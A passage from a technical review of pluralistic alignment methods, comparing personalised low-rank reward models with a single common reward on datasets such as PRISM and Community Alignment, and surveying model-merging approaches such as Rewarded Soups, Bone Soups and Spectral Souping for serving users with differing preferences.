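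By Jensen's inequality, for a concave f, the average welfare of individual responses can never exceed the welfare of average rewards. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues for using the average welfare of individual responses, so that a policy that is unfair every time it runs doesn't count as fair. But an assistant that answers thousands of questions is closer to the repeated use for which Kim and colleagues recommend the welfare of expected utilities. It may not need to randomise, because someone who loses on one question can win on another.

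When the system applies f first, the combined reward is generally not a weighted sum of the basis rewards, so a developer can't express it as K weights. Scoring individual responses still takes little compute with the low-rank model. For 16 drafts, a million people and K = 8, computing everyone's rewards takes 128 million multiplications, and the system can then apply any welfare function to the results.

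A voting rule can also require a ranking that no setting of the reward weights produces. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rules that combine people's rankings into one linear reward function. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) explains that a linear reward can't produce every ranking when there are fewer features than responses. If the basis rewards of one response lie halfway between those of two others, that response can never come first or last on its own, which rules out four of the six possible orders.

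### Errors in people's rewards carry over

The reduction is only as accurate as the low-rank model. If each person's fitted reward is within ε of their true reward for every response, the weighted sum of fitted rewards is also within ε of the true weighted sum, and the response with the highest fitted sum is at most 2ε worse than the true best.

When many people's fitted rewards are averaged, independent errors largely cancel. If 10,000 people have equal weights and each fitted reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Averaging over more people doesn't reduce errors they share, such as the gap in every group member's reward when the basis omits a quality the group cares about.

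At low values of p, even independent errors stop cancelling. Suppose a million people all have a true expected reward of 0.5, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.01, so a rule that maximises the minimum will focus on the person whose reward is most underestimated.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues bound how far such errors can reduce welfare when the developer maximises the geometric mean of expected rewards. They choose a policy by its welfare under the least favourable rewards that are still consistent with the data. For N parties who each provide m comparisons, and embeddings with D dimensions, the loss is at most of order

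C · √[(K² + D·K²·log D / N + log N) / m]

where C measures how well the comparisons cover the kinds of response that the best policy gives. For a million parties, D = 4,096 and K = 8, the K² term dominates, and the whole expression is about C·√(80/m).

The theorem also requires m to be much larger than D, so each party must supply many thousands of comparisons. Few individuals would answer that many questions. Zhong, Gao and colleagues allow a party to be a group whose members pool their answers, which makes the requirement more realistic but leaves out disagreements within each group.

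## Do shared rewards predict real people's choices better than one common reward?

In most tests with real people, low-rank reward models predict choices about as well as one common reward, or one to two percentage points better. Some gains with simulated users are much larger, and the biggest published gain with real people hasn't held up.

These tests usually measure held-out accuracy, the share of new comparisons where the model gives a higher reward to the response the person chose. Random guessing would score 50%. The common reward is a single Bradley–Terry reward function fit to everyone's combined comparisons. It is harder to beat than an off-the-shelf reward model because it also learns what this group of people likes.

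### Two datasets of real choices

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected PRISM from English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples from the US and UK that match the census. Participants answered a survey about their background and what they want from a language model, then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models and rated the responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* focuses on value-laden and controversial topics, where people tend to disagree.

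The median participant supplied only 19 comparisons. This count comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, who built a larger dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of them are not in English. Annotators picked their favourite of four responses, and the median annotator did this 67 times over 26 conversations. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas each PRISM prompt has only one annotator. (The same paper reports a survey of 15,000 people, who are a separate group.)

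The datasets also differ in where the responses came from. In PRISM, different models wrote the opening responses independently. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues told one model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values.

### The favourable results

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students and postdocs in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned the person's weights from the first 15 choices, and the researchers used the last 15 as a test. In the test, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a revision of it that PReF had picked from a large pool to suit that person. The volunteers preferred the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

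The basis rewards came entirely from simulated users, so it's encouraging that they worked on real people. But their success doesn't show that different people needed different answers, because the revisions followed traits such as "engaging" and "confident", which might please almost everyone. Shenfeld and colleagues could have checked this by using a common reward to pick from the same pool, or by showing each volunteer the answer PReF had picked for someone else.

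PReF's apparently stronger results on PRISM come from a language model playing the participants. After ten answers per user, PReF's responses beat non-personalised ones 80.2% of the time. To choose between two responses, the language model was given a profile of the participant and instructed to ignore which response was better in general. This setup probably exaggerates how much the real participants would have disagreed with each other.

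Bose and colleagues reported the largest gain with real people. They split 1,286 PRISM participants into two equal groups, learned the basis from one, and fitted only the weights for the other, with about four examples per person. LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices in both groups. The common reward predicted 64.0% in the first group and 61.0% in the second, or 62.5% overall.

They also used a Reddit dataset in which 40 real raters compared summaries of posts. With 150 training examples per rater, LoRe scored 66.5% and the common reward 63.7%. On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, LoRe scored 93.8% and the common reward 86.4% when tastes were most diverse. These simulated users satisfy the low-rank assumption exactly, because Bose and colleagues built each one's preferences as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models.

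### Other groups' results on the same data

Three later studies compared personalised methods with a common reward on PRISM. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) propose meta reward modelling, a low-rank method that learns starting weights meant to suit a new person after one small update. Lee, Kweon and colleagues tested their variational reward factorisation. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a language model to read a person's past choices, write a description of the person and a list of scoring criteria, and then score the responses.

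| Dataset | Study | Common reward | LoRe | PAL | Study's new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 62.5 | 71.0 | 64.9 | LoRe |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| PRISM | Lee, Kweon and colleagues | 60.1 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
| PRISM, selected users | Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 63.3 | not tested | 56.7 | 65.3 |
| Reddit | Bose and colleagues | 63.7 | 66.5 | 64.1 | LoRe |
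| Reddit | Cai and colleagues | 68.1 | 68.6 | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| Reddit | Lee, Kweon and colleagues | 60.9 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| PersonalLLM, simulated | Bose and colleagues | 86.4 | 93.8 | 85.7 | LoRe |
| PersonalLLM, simulated | Lee, Kweon and colleagues | 90.4 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 95.3 |

The studies used different base models and data splits, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. LoRe's lead of 8.5 points on PRISM disappears in both reruns. Each new method beats the common reward, but only by 0.5 to 2 points on PRISM, and it's not clear how much of that gain comes from personalisation.

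Meta reward modelling, for example, gives extra weight in training to people whose choices it predicts badly. Without this weighting, it scored 64.5%, almost the same as the common reward. Cai and colleagues also report 65.3% with newer embeddings, but they compare this with a common reward that used the old ones. They conclude that most personalised methods offer only limited improvements over the common reward.

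The gain from variational reward factorisation depends heavily on its special training loss. When Lee, Kweon and colleagues replaced that loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, so personal weights alone were not enough to beat the common reward.

P-GenRM has the largest gain of the three on PRISM, but its test included only participants whom an earlier filter had selected as highly personalisable. Its accuracy rose to 68.1% when it averaged 16 scores based on the person's own history and eight based on similar people's histories. Averaging many noisy scores would probably help a non-personalised judge too, so it is fairer to compare 65.3% with 63.3%.

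### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues tested this more directly. They used their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to fit the shared and personal parts of everyone's weights, then set every personal part to zero and checked whether the predictions got worse.

On Community Alignment, shared rewards didn't predict people's choices better than one common reward. The personal part changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. The ± covers only variation across training runs and values of K, but the test set had 9,010 pairs, so a gain of a full percentage point would probably have been visible.

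This test used 200 people who wrote in English and had at least 50 usable pairs each, with a median of 225. Eldagla and colleagues also checked two reasons why the method might have missed a real effect. Removing the penalty that keeps deviations small made no difference, and neither did looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

They then fitted the model on 140 people, froze the basis and the shared part, and learned a deviation for each of the other 60.

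| Pairs from each new person | Shared part only | With a personal part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting to the new person never helped. With five or ten pairs, it seems to have fitted noise, although the differences are about as large as their error bars.

The shared part beat the off-the-shelf reward model by 2.9 points on these 60 people, even though it was not trained on their choices. On PRISM, it scored 63.3%, against 59.0% for the off-the-shelf model. Researchers who compare a personalised model only with the off-the-shelf one could easily mistake this gain for a benefit of personalisation.

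On both datasets, a person's own fitted reward also predicted their choices no better than the reward fitted to a randomly chosen other person. This would make stakeholder weights almost irrelevant to a shared decision, because if everyone's fitted reward is nearly the same, the weighted sum is too, whoever gets the most weight. An operator could double a group's weight and see no change in the answers, even if the group's members want something different.

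### The fault in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues found two faults in the public code for LoRe. The more serious one was that the code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could then identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone, even in the held-out pairs. When they formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, which is no better than the off-the-shelf reward model. These figures seem to be for PRISM, the dataset whose embeddings they had to recompute.

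The code also left out the layer that produces the off-the-shelf reward model's score and mistakenly used a column from an internal layer instead. This affected both the baseline accuracy that LoRe was compared with and the penalty meant to keep the basis close to the original reward.

It's still unclear how the formatting fault produced the published results. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence in which Bose and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to this fault, but don't explain why the published figure was 71.0% rather than 98%. A common reward trained on the same files could also have used the brackets, so the fault doesn't obviously explain why LoRe beat it.

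Even with the corrected data, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the off-the-shelf model on Community Alignment, while Reward Basis Decomposition scored 3.0 points above it. LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training pairs. This isn't surprising, because with K = 8 its basis has 32,768 parameters and there were only about 27,000 training pairs. Reward Basis Decomposition has just as many parameters in its basis, but it penalises large rewards, which limits memorisation.

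### Could the method have found personal preferences?

A null result could simply mean that the method doesn't work, so Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences and tried to recover them.

In one test, 60 simulated people judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. For 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two people gave opposite answers. A common reward predicted 52.2% of held-out choices, barely better than chance, while each person's own fitted reward predicted 91.1%.

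The other test used the embeddings of real PRISM responses with a planted preference. One group of users favoured a certain direction in the embedding space and the other group opposed it. With 15 pairs per person, about as many as PRISM provides, personal rewards reached 87.7% accuracy and the common reward reached 57.3%. Without the planted preference, personal rewards reached 54.2%.

However, the planted preference was very strong, at half the typical length of the difference between two responses' embeddings. If such a difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of its length would lie along any one direction, so the planted preference was about 32 times stronger than that. Fifteen pairs were enough to find a preference this large, but the test doesn't show whether the method could find a mild preference for shorter answers. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge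 that weaker preferences, or ones encoded differently, may have gone undetected.

### Why might personal weights add so little?

Some evidence from P-GenRM suggests that people's choices in these datasets don't differ mostly by chance, although that would be the simplest explanation. When P-GenRM scored responses using only the histories of eight similar people instead of the person's own, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 57.7%. In another experiment, Zhang, Lin and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to predict choices on a 15% sample of PRISM. It got 62.4% right with no information about the person, and 66.2% with the person's stated preferences and a profile it inferred.

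So PRISM probably contains some usable information about individuals. But a person's history can include earlier turns of the same conversation, so P-GenRM may partly be learning about the topic instead of the person's lasting tastes. Its result is also hard to generalise because the users were selected.

Another possibility is that people differ, but the responses they were offered were too similar to reveal it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this in their survey by offering hand-picked responses that ranged from traditional to secular, and from a focus on security to a focus on self-expression. People in all five countries differed widely. The 21 models they tested nearly always gave secular and self-expressive answers in English, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four independently generated responses included a traditional one.

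Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried to train models towards each of these values using PRISM's prompts, with an AI judge choosing the preferred responses. Models trained on PRISM's original responses beat the untrained model only about half the time, while those trained on deliberately diverse responses won about 70–90% of the time. PRISM is therefore poorly suited to finding differences in values. But Community Alignment uses diverse responses, and Eldagla and colleagues found no personal effect there either. They used only English data, which may have removed much of the variation between countries.

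Having few comparisons per person is an obvious possible explanation for the PRISM results, but a weaker one for Community Alignment. A typical person there still had about 135 training pairs after some data was set aside for tuning and testing. The Reddit raters had 100 or 150, and for them LoRe beat the common reward in all three studies that tested it. Those raters all did one narrow task, so a preference such as liking longer summaries could affect nearly every choice they made. However, the 135 pairs from Community Alignment probably contain less information than they seem to, because one choice among four responses produces three pairs.

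The embeddings may also leave out what people disagree about. LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition both use frozen embeddings from a reward model trained to judge general quality. That training may not preserve details such as whether a condolence message is religious or secular. The planted preferences can't test this explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them within those same embeddings. P-GenRM works from the text itself, which could explain its larger gain. But Lee, Kweon and colleagues fine-tuned a whole model instead of freezing it, and their version of LoRe still only tied with the common reward.

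Finally, a fixed weighted sum may be too simple. Zhang, Lin and colleagues give the example of someone who wants short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. A single weight on length can't represent both unless the basis rewards depend on the situation. However, more flexible formulas didn't help by themselves when Cai and colleagues tested two methods that process a person's past choices with a neural network, mostly using the same embeddings. These methods scored 64.2% and 64.3% on PRISM, compared with 64.4% for the common reward.

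The embeddings and the similar responses seem the most plausible causes of the result on PRISM. The result on Community Alignment is harder to explain, and so far it comes from one study with one embedding model and 200 people.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Asking people the same question twice, a few weeks apart, would separate lasting tastes from chance. Suppose 62% of people choose response A over B. In one possible population, 70% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and everyone picks their preferred response 80% of the time. In another, everyone has the same slight preference for A and picks it 62% of the time. A perfect common reward would predict 62% of choices in both populations. A perfect personal reward would predict 80% in the first but still only 62% in the second. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two populations from a single round of answers, but people in the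 first would repeat their earlier answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% in the second.

Community Alignment allows a rougher version of this test, because many people judged the same prompts. If tastes are stable, two people who often agree on one half of their shared prompts should also agree more often than average on the other half. The test doesn't require a reward model or embeddings, so a positive result would show that the data contains the information and current methods miss it.

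The Reddit data could show whether more comparisons per person help. Each rater labelled about 3,750 pairs, but these studies used at most 150 per person for training. If the gap between personal and common rewards keeps growing at 500 and 1,500 pairs, lack of data is a large part of the problem.

Researchers could test the embeddings by checking whether a weighted sum of their numbers separates the traditional from the secular responses among the hand-picked survey responses, whose values are known. If no weighted sum does, no choice of basis weights will represent that preference. If one does, but personal weights still don't help people who answered hundreds of questions about such responses, the next thing to try would be a more flexible reward function.

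## Can one set of merged models serve many users?

Even when a developer knows how much weight people put on each reward, they still need a model that follows those weights. A conditioned policy is one option. Merging is another: the developer trains one expert per reward, always starting from the same base model, and averages the experts' parameters in the requested proportions:

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_K·θ_K

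Here θ_k lists all of expert k's parameters, and the merge coefficients λ₁ to λ_K are usually non-negative and sum to one. For a user with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on humour, the standard recipe multiplies the helpfulness expert's parameters by 0.7 and the humour expert's by 0.3, then adds them. Averaging works because the experts share a starting point and training moves them only a short distance from it. Averaging two unrelated networks would produce gibberish. The result is one ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than a single expert. LambdaMix mixes adapters in a similar way but trains them together.

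Libraries of separately trained experts have covered as many as 29 rewards, while most conditioned policies cover two or three. In tests with simulated users, the merged models follow individual preferences fairly well. But the main studies didn't test whether one merged model can serve a large group.

### Rewarded Soups and Personalized Soups

The approach goes back to Rewarded Soups, a 2023 method by Ramé and colleagues. In *Personalized Soups*, later that year, Jang, Kim and colleagues extended it to conflicting preferences. They trained six experts in three opposing pairs: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. Picking one from each pair gives eight combinations, each a merge of three experts.

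The main alternative was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences written in the prompt. The merged models won 53% of decided comparisons when GPT-4 judged, but only 44% when 24 crowdworkers judged. Because the judges disagreed and there were only 50 test prompts, it's hard to tell which approach is better.

Merging took much less training to extend to new preferences. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic tone, the number of combinations doubled to 16. Merging required training only two more experts, while the rival method required retraining on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then chose the merged models 59% of the time.

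With n pairs of opposing preferences, there are 2^n combinations but only 2n experts to train, so Jang and colleagues describe the reduction in training as exponential. It is exponential compared with a method that trains on every combination, but conditioned policies such as MAESTRO train on only a sample of weights.

### Why a merge can miss the best compromise

Using reward weights as merge coefficients is only a rule of thumb. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show why with a toy model that has two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

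r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The expert for r₁ ends up at (1, 1) and the expert for r₂ at (3, −1), so merging them equally gives (2, 0). But the equally weighted sum of the rewards is highest at (2, −0.6). The factor of 4 makes r₂ fall faster than r₁ as y moves away from each reward's ideal value, so the best compromise on y is closer to −1 than to 1. Merging doesn't account for this because it uses only the experts' final positions, not how steeply each reward falls around them.

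If r₁ and r₂ are two people's rewards, the merge gives the first person −2 and the second −5, while the best compromise gives them −3.56 and −1.64. Equal coefficients therefore favour the person whose reward is less sensitive. Rescaling r₂ wouldn't fix this, because r₂ is more sensitive than r₁ to y but not to x.

Xie and colleagues solve this by training each expert on a mixture of rewards. In the toy example, an expert trained on 60% r₁ and 40% r₂ ends up at (1.8, −0.45), and one trained on the reverse mixture at (2.2, −0.71). Their midpoint, (2, −0.58), is almost exactly right.

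The user's weights now have to be converted into merge coefficients. If each expert puts a share m on its main reward and b = (1 − m)/(K − 1) on each of the others, a weight of w_k on reward k requires

λ_k = (w_k − b) / (m − b)

Equal weights still give equal coefficients. But for a user who only cares about r₁, the coefficients are 3 and −2, so the merge extrapolates well beyond both experts. In the toy example, the merged model ends up at (1, 0.06), although an expert trained on r₁ alone would have reached the ideal point, (1, 1). Mixed training therefore improves results for balanced weights but can worsen them for extreme ones. This may be worthwhile for shared decisions, because averaging many people's weights usually gives fairly balanced weights.

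For language models, Xie and colleagues choose m from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after a short training run with each. On Llama-2-7B, mixed training raised hypervolume for helpfulness against harmlessness from 1.06 to 1.24. In a summarisation task, hypervolume rose from 0.61 to 1.12, but Rewards-in-Context scored higher, at 1.23. They tested at most three objectives at once and evaluated the outputs only with reward models and GPT-4.

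Mixed training also makes a library harder to extend. A developer can add a reward to a set of single-reward experts with one training run, but would have to retrain every mixed expert because the new reward belongs in every mixture.

### Averaging output scores instead of parameters

A developer can also keep the experts separate, run all of them, and average their scores for each possible next token, as Multi-Objective Decoding (2024) does. The method has some theoretical support, because the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards comes from summing the experts' log-probabilities with the same weights.

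However, that result is about whole responses, and a language model picks one token at a time. Suppose a response can open with X or Y. X has two possible continuations, one worth 4 to Ana and 0 to Ben, the other worth 0 to Ana and 4 to Ben. Y has only one, worth 3 to both. If we ignore the KL penalty, Ana's expert scores X at 4 and Y at 3, because it scores X as if Ana's favourite continuation will follow. Ben's expert gives the same scores, but as if Ben's favourite will follow. The averaged scores therefore favour X, even though either continuation of X is worth only 2 on average and Y is worth 3.

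The more obvious problem is the memory and computation the system needs. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Merge and Guide* that it has to load and run every expert for each token.

The extra computation brought little benefit in the Bone Soups experiments. For helpfulness and harmlessness, averaging output scores reached a hypervolume of 1.08, compared with 1.06 for merging single-reward experts. For helpfulness and humour, averaging did slightly worse than merging, at 1.09 compared with 1.12.

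*Merge and Guide* combines the two approaches. One merged model generates the text and a second merged model adjusts the first model's scores for each token, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of objectives.

### Inferring merge coefficients from choices

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a method called Bayesian Pairwise Merging to infer a user's weights from choices between two answers. Most people can make such choices, though few could state a weight for each of 29 experts. The researchers built libraries of 29 experts for summarising radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories. Each expert is a low-rank adapter trained with one standard quality measure as its reward. Because these rewards are fixed in advance, rather than learned from a population as in LoRe, the method needs no data from other users.

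For each comparison, the method scores both answers on every reward, standardises the scores and takes the differences. It then divides the differences by the largest one, ignoring signs, so (2, −1, 0.5) becomes (1, −0.5, 0.25). If d is the resulting list, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that the person picks the first answer as

1 / (1 + exp(−w·d / τ))

where w is the person's reward weights and τ is a temperature that allows some people to choose more consistently than others. Dividing by the largest difference discards its size, so the formula treats a choice between two nearly identical answers like a choice between two very different ones.

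The method starts from a prior that treats all rewards alike and updates it with the person's choices. It uses the average of the updated distribution as the merge coefficients. If the person has made no choices, every expert gets equal weight in the merge.

Language models simulated the users, with six or seven personas per task, such as an emergency doctor or a librarian. The table shows how often each persona preferred the Bayesian method's output to a rival's after 100 comparisons. The percentages exclude ties, so 50% means the persona preferred each method's output equally often.

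| Rival | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform merge | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Base model without experts | 76.8% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Maximum likelihood | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Adapted Spectral Souping | 24.3% | 15.6% | 33.2% |
| Separate training for each persona | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

The method beat the uniform merge in all three tasks with as few as ten comparisons. However, the uniform merge may be a weak baseline, because in the radiology library it gives each expert only 3.4% of the total weight, whether or not the persona cares about that expert's reward.

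Simpler estimates often did better. Maximum likelihood fits the same formula without the prior, and its merged models won in all three tasks. They also won with 500 comparisons, but by a smaller margin. A plausible reason is that the prior pulls the coefficients towards the uniform merge, while these personas needed more extreme ones.

Adapted Spectral Souping won by a larger margin, except on radiology summaries with 500 comparisons, where the two methods tied. It differs in allowing negative coefficients and in how it merges adapters. A low-rank adapter is a product B·A, so a developer can average either the products or the two factors. Shen and colleagues' own method averages the factors. If one adapter has A = 1 and B = 1, and another has A = −1 and B = −1, both make the same change to the model. But the averages of A and B are both zero, so the merged adapter does nothing. Adapters that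 start from the same values will rarely end up this far apart, but averaging factors can still lose part of what the experts have in common.

With up to 100 comparisons, the Bayesian method's coefficients varied less than the maximum-likelihood ones when Shen and colleagues used different subsets of a persona's choices. The method also gives uncertainty intervals. In simulations that satisfied its assumptions, the 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. But intervals from the prior alone were about as wide and about as accurate, so the choices had added little information about individual weights.

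Shen and colleagues also had personas judge each other's models. In all six pairs they tested, each persona preferred the model fitted to its own choices. The merges therefore capture differences in taste as well as general quality. PReF's test with volunteers couldn't establish this. But Shen and colleagues wrote the personas to have diverse preferences, and their only human test used one annotator, a co-author who judged according to two assigned descriptions.

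To show that the merged model is the best available, they also have to assume that the best merge coefficients equal the reward weights. The Bone Soups example violates this assumption. When the two rewards are weighted equally, the best merge of the two single-reward experts is 29% the r₁ expert and 71% the r₂ expert. This merge has an average reward of −2.86, compared with −3.5 for the equal merge and −2.6 for the best point anywhere.

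A developer could avoid the assumption by generating text with several merges and keeping the merge whose text has the highest weighted reward. Repeating this for every user would take a lot of computation, but for a shared model the developer would do it only once for each setting of the stakeholder weights.

### Spectral Souping

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, combine value functions. If the model has written the text s so far, the value Q(s, a) is the total reward it can still earn, net of later KL penalties, by choosing token a next and then continuing as well as possible. The method trains K base policies on different rewards and mixes their value functions:

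π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp([λ₁Q₁(s, a) + … + λ_K·Q_K(s, a)] / β′)

Here β′ is a constant that keeps the mixture from becoming too extreme. A base policy's output scores are the reference model's scores plus the policy's own scaled value function, so this method averages output scores. Unlike in plain averaging, λ doesn't have to match the user's reward weights. Logistic regression on the new user's choices sets the coefficients, which can be negative.

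Learning the coefficients doesn't remove the problem with the openings X and Y. Both value functions score X at 4 and Y at 3, so any positive coefficients rank X above Y. Making both coefficients negative would reverse that ranking, but would also steer the model toward low rewards elsewhere.

Chow and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the mixture can be than a policy trained for that user. The bound adds up three errors:

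- the difference between the user's own value function and the mixture of base value functions
- the mismatch between the user's reward weights and the relative sizes of the coefficients
- a penalty for negative coefficients

With a rich enough set of base policies, the error in the value function disappears, but the other two errors can remain, so the bound doesn't reach zero. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this, although they claim in their introduction that performance can get arbitrarily close to that of a tailored policy. The method may still perform better than the bound suggests. The same theorem limits the distance between the two policies, and this distance falls to zero when the value function fits perfectly. Identical policies earn identical rewards, so at least some of the remaining bound comes from the proof.

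The experiments used three benchmarks, each with five simulated users whom the base policies hadn't been trained on. The table compares the results with those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning on each user's own feedback. Chow and colleagues also removed base policies one by one, and the last column gives the number at which performance dropped sharply.

| Benchmark | Base policies | Share of the tailored policy's performance | Sharp drop at |
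| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | 30 | 83% | 7 |
| Writing prompts for an image generator | 32 | 88% | 5 |
| Sleep coaching | 15 | 72% | 13 |

Spectral Souping also beat Personalized Soups, even after Chow and colleagues tuned the latter's coefficients. The 30 instruction-following policies came from different weightings of only four attributes, so it isn't surprising that a few of them were enough. Sleep coaching needed nearly all of its 15 policies and had the lowest score, which suggests that a larger set might have helped. But adding policies makes the system slower, because Chow and colleagues put adapters in all the intermediate layers and each base policy therefore needs its own forward pass.

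### What happens as more experts are merged?

A uniform merge keeps what the experts have in common and dilutes what is specific to each. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, model the experts' parameter changes as random numbers with variance σ² and correlation ρ. The average of k such changes has variance

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With ρ = 0.2, this is 0.36σ² for five experts and 0.28σ² for ten. It can't fall below 0.2σ², so most of the possible cancellation comes from the first few experts.

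Their experiments merged two to ten adapters using two methods that search for good combinations. With one method, accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 11.8% with two adapters to 15.8% with four, then slipped to 15.4% with ten. On commonsense questions, it peaked at 71.1% with six adapters and was 69.9% with ten. The declines are small, but the extra adapters did not improve accuracy.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 10,866 merged models with up to nine experts and 72 billion parameters. The average loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, closely followed

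L = floor + A / (k + b)

where k is the number of experts and b is small. If b is zero, five experts provide 80% of the improvement that is possible beyond one expert, and nine provide 89%. Larger base models had a lower floor.

These results are a poor guide to merging preferences. Many of the experts specialised in subjects such as algebra or chemistry, where doing better in one doesn't require doing worse in another, whereas preferences for concise and thorough answers conflict. An average score can also stay flat while one person's expert shrinks from a fifth of the merged model to a thousandth. The ten-style test in Panacea is closer to merging preferences, and merging ten separately trained models did far worse in that test than training one conditioned model.

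Experts that perform well individually can also merge badly because their parameter changes conflict, a problem called parameter interference. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that training language experts for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the merged models by at least 2.4 points with every merging method tested. Developers should therefore decide when to stop training by testing the merged model, not the individual experts.

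### One adapter per user or a shared library?

A developer could instead train a private adapter for every user. In a common set-up, each adapter has about 4.19 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that is 8.4 megabytes per user, or 8.4 terabytes for a million users. *User as Engram* (2026) gives 14.2 terabytes for a million users in its own set-up.

A shared library is much smaller. *SPRInG* (2026) puts the size of one fairly small adapter at 6.2 megabytes. At that size, 29 adapters take up 180 megabytes, and each person adds 29 numbers, or 58 bytes. The total for a million people is less than 240 megabytes.

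The library is larger if the experts are full models, and a system that merges on demand has to store all K of them, as Chen and Kwok (2024) point out in *Pareto Merging*. Their method instead merges the experts once and adds a small low-rank part that changes with the user's weights. For an image model, this part added about 0.5% to the number of parameters.

A large company can afford a few terabytes of storage, so the lack of data from each person may be a bigger obstacle. *PLUME* (2026) warns that private adapters often overfit because some users provide little or poor data. Shrinking the adapters isn't an easy fix, since performance drops significantly at lower ranks. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) instead keeps about 32,000 parameters per user and shares another 205 million among all users.

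*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) measures how much users' private adapters have in common. Thirty-two directions found in one group's adapters captured 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size. The same number of random directions captured less than 1%.

LINEUP, the method proposed in the study, uses one bank of 32 components for all users. It selects a few candidates based on a user's history, mixes them according to the current request, and then applies a final correction using eight numbers stored for that user. For 1,024 users, it needs about 151 megabytes, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters. It also scored better than private adapters on all six tasks in the study.

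The eight numbers contribute little to this result. On one classification task, accuracy was 64.5% with the final correction and 63.4% without it. When random components replaced the candidates chosen from the user's history, accuracy without the correction fell to 49.7%. So most of the personal information comes from the history, and the system needs that history as well as the eight numbers.

Accuracy also fell, to 58.5%, when the mixture ignored the current request. The best mixture for a person therefore seems to depend on the request, so methods that give each person one fixed set of merge coefficients may lose accuracy.

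### One merged model for a whole group

For a shared decision, everyone uses the same merged model. If person u's own model has coefficients w_u, and s_u is their stakeholder weight, then

s₁θ(w₁) + … + s_N·θ(w_N) = θ(W)

where W is the weighted average of everyone's coefficients, just as it was for basis weights. Averaging a million personal models is therefore the same as merging the library once.

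This means a group model takes little compute to build, but it may not serve the group well. The average of several people's ideal coefficients may suit none of them, and in the Bone Soups example it also misses the best compromise.

The experiments on Bayesian Pairwise Merging and Spectral Souping show that a large library of models can be adapted to one simulated person at a time, but they don't test whether one model can satisfy many people. Shen and colleagues merged up to 29 experts, but for only six or seven personas per task. Chow and colleagues combined up to 32 base policies for five users per benchmark. Both studies fitted a separate model to each user's choices in their main tests.

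Researchers could easily extend Shen and colleagues' story-writing experiment to a small group. They could average the seven personas' coefficients, merge the experts once, and have each persona compare the result with the uniform merge and with its own model. A larger version with a few hundred real people would show how much each person loses by sharing a model. It could also test whether giving a group more weight moves the answers towards what its members prefer.

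## Can written descriptions or activation steering replace weight vectors?

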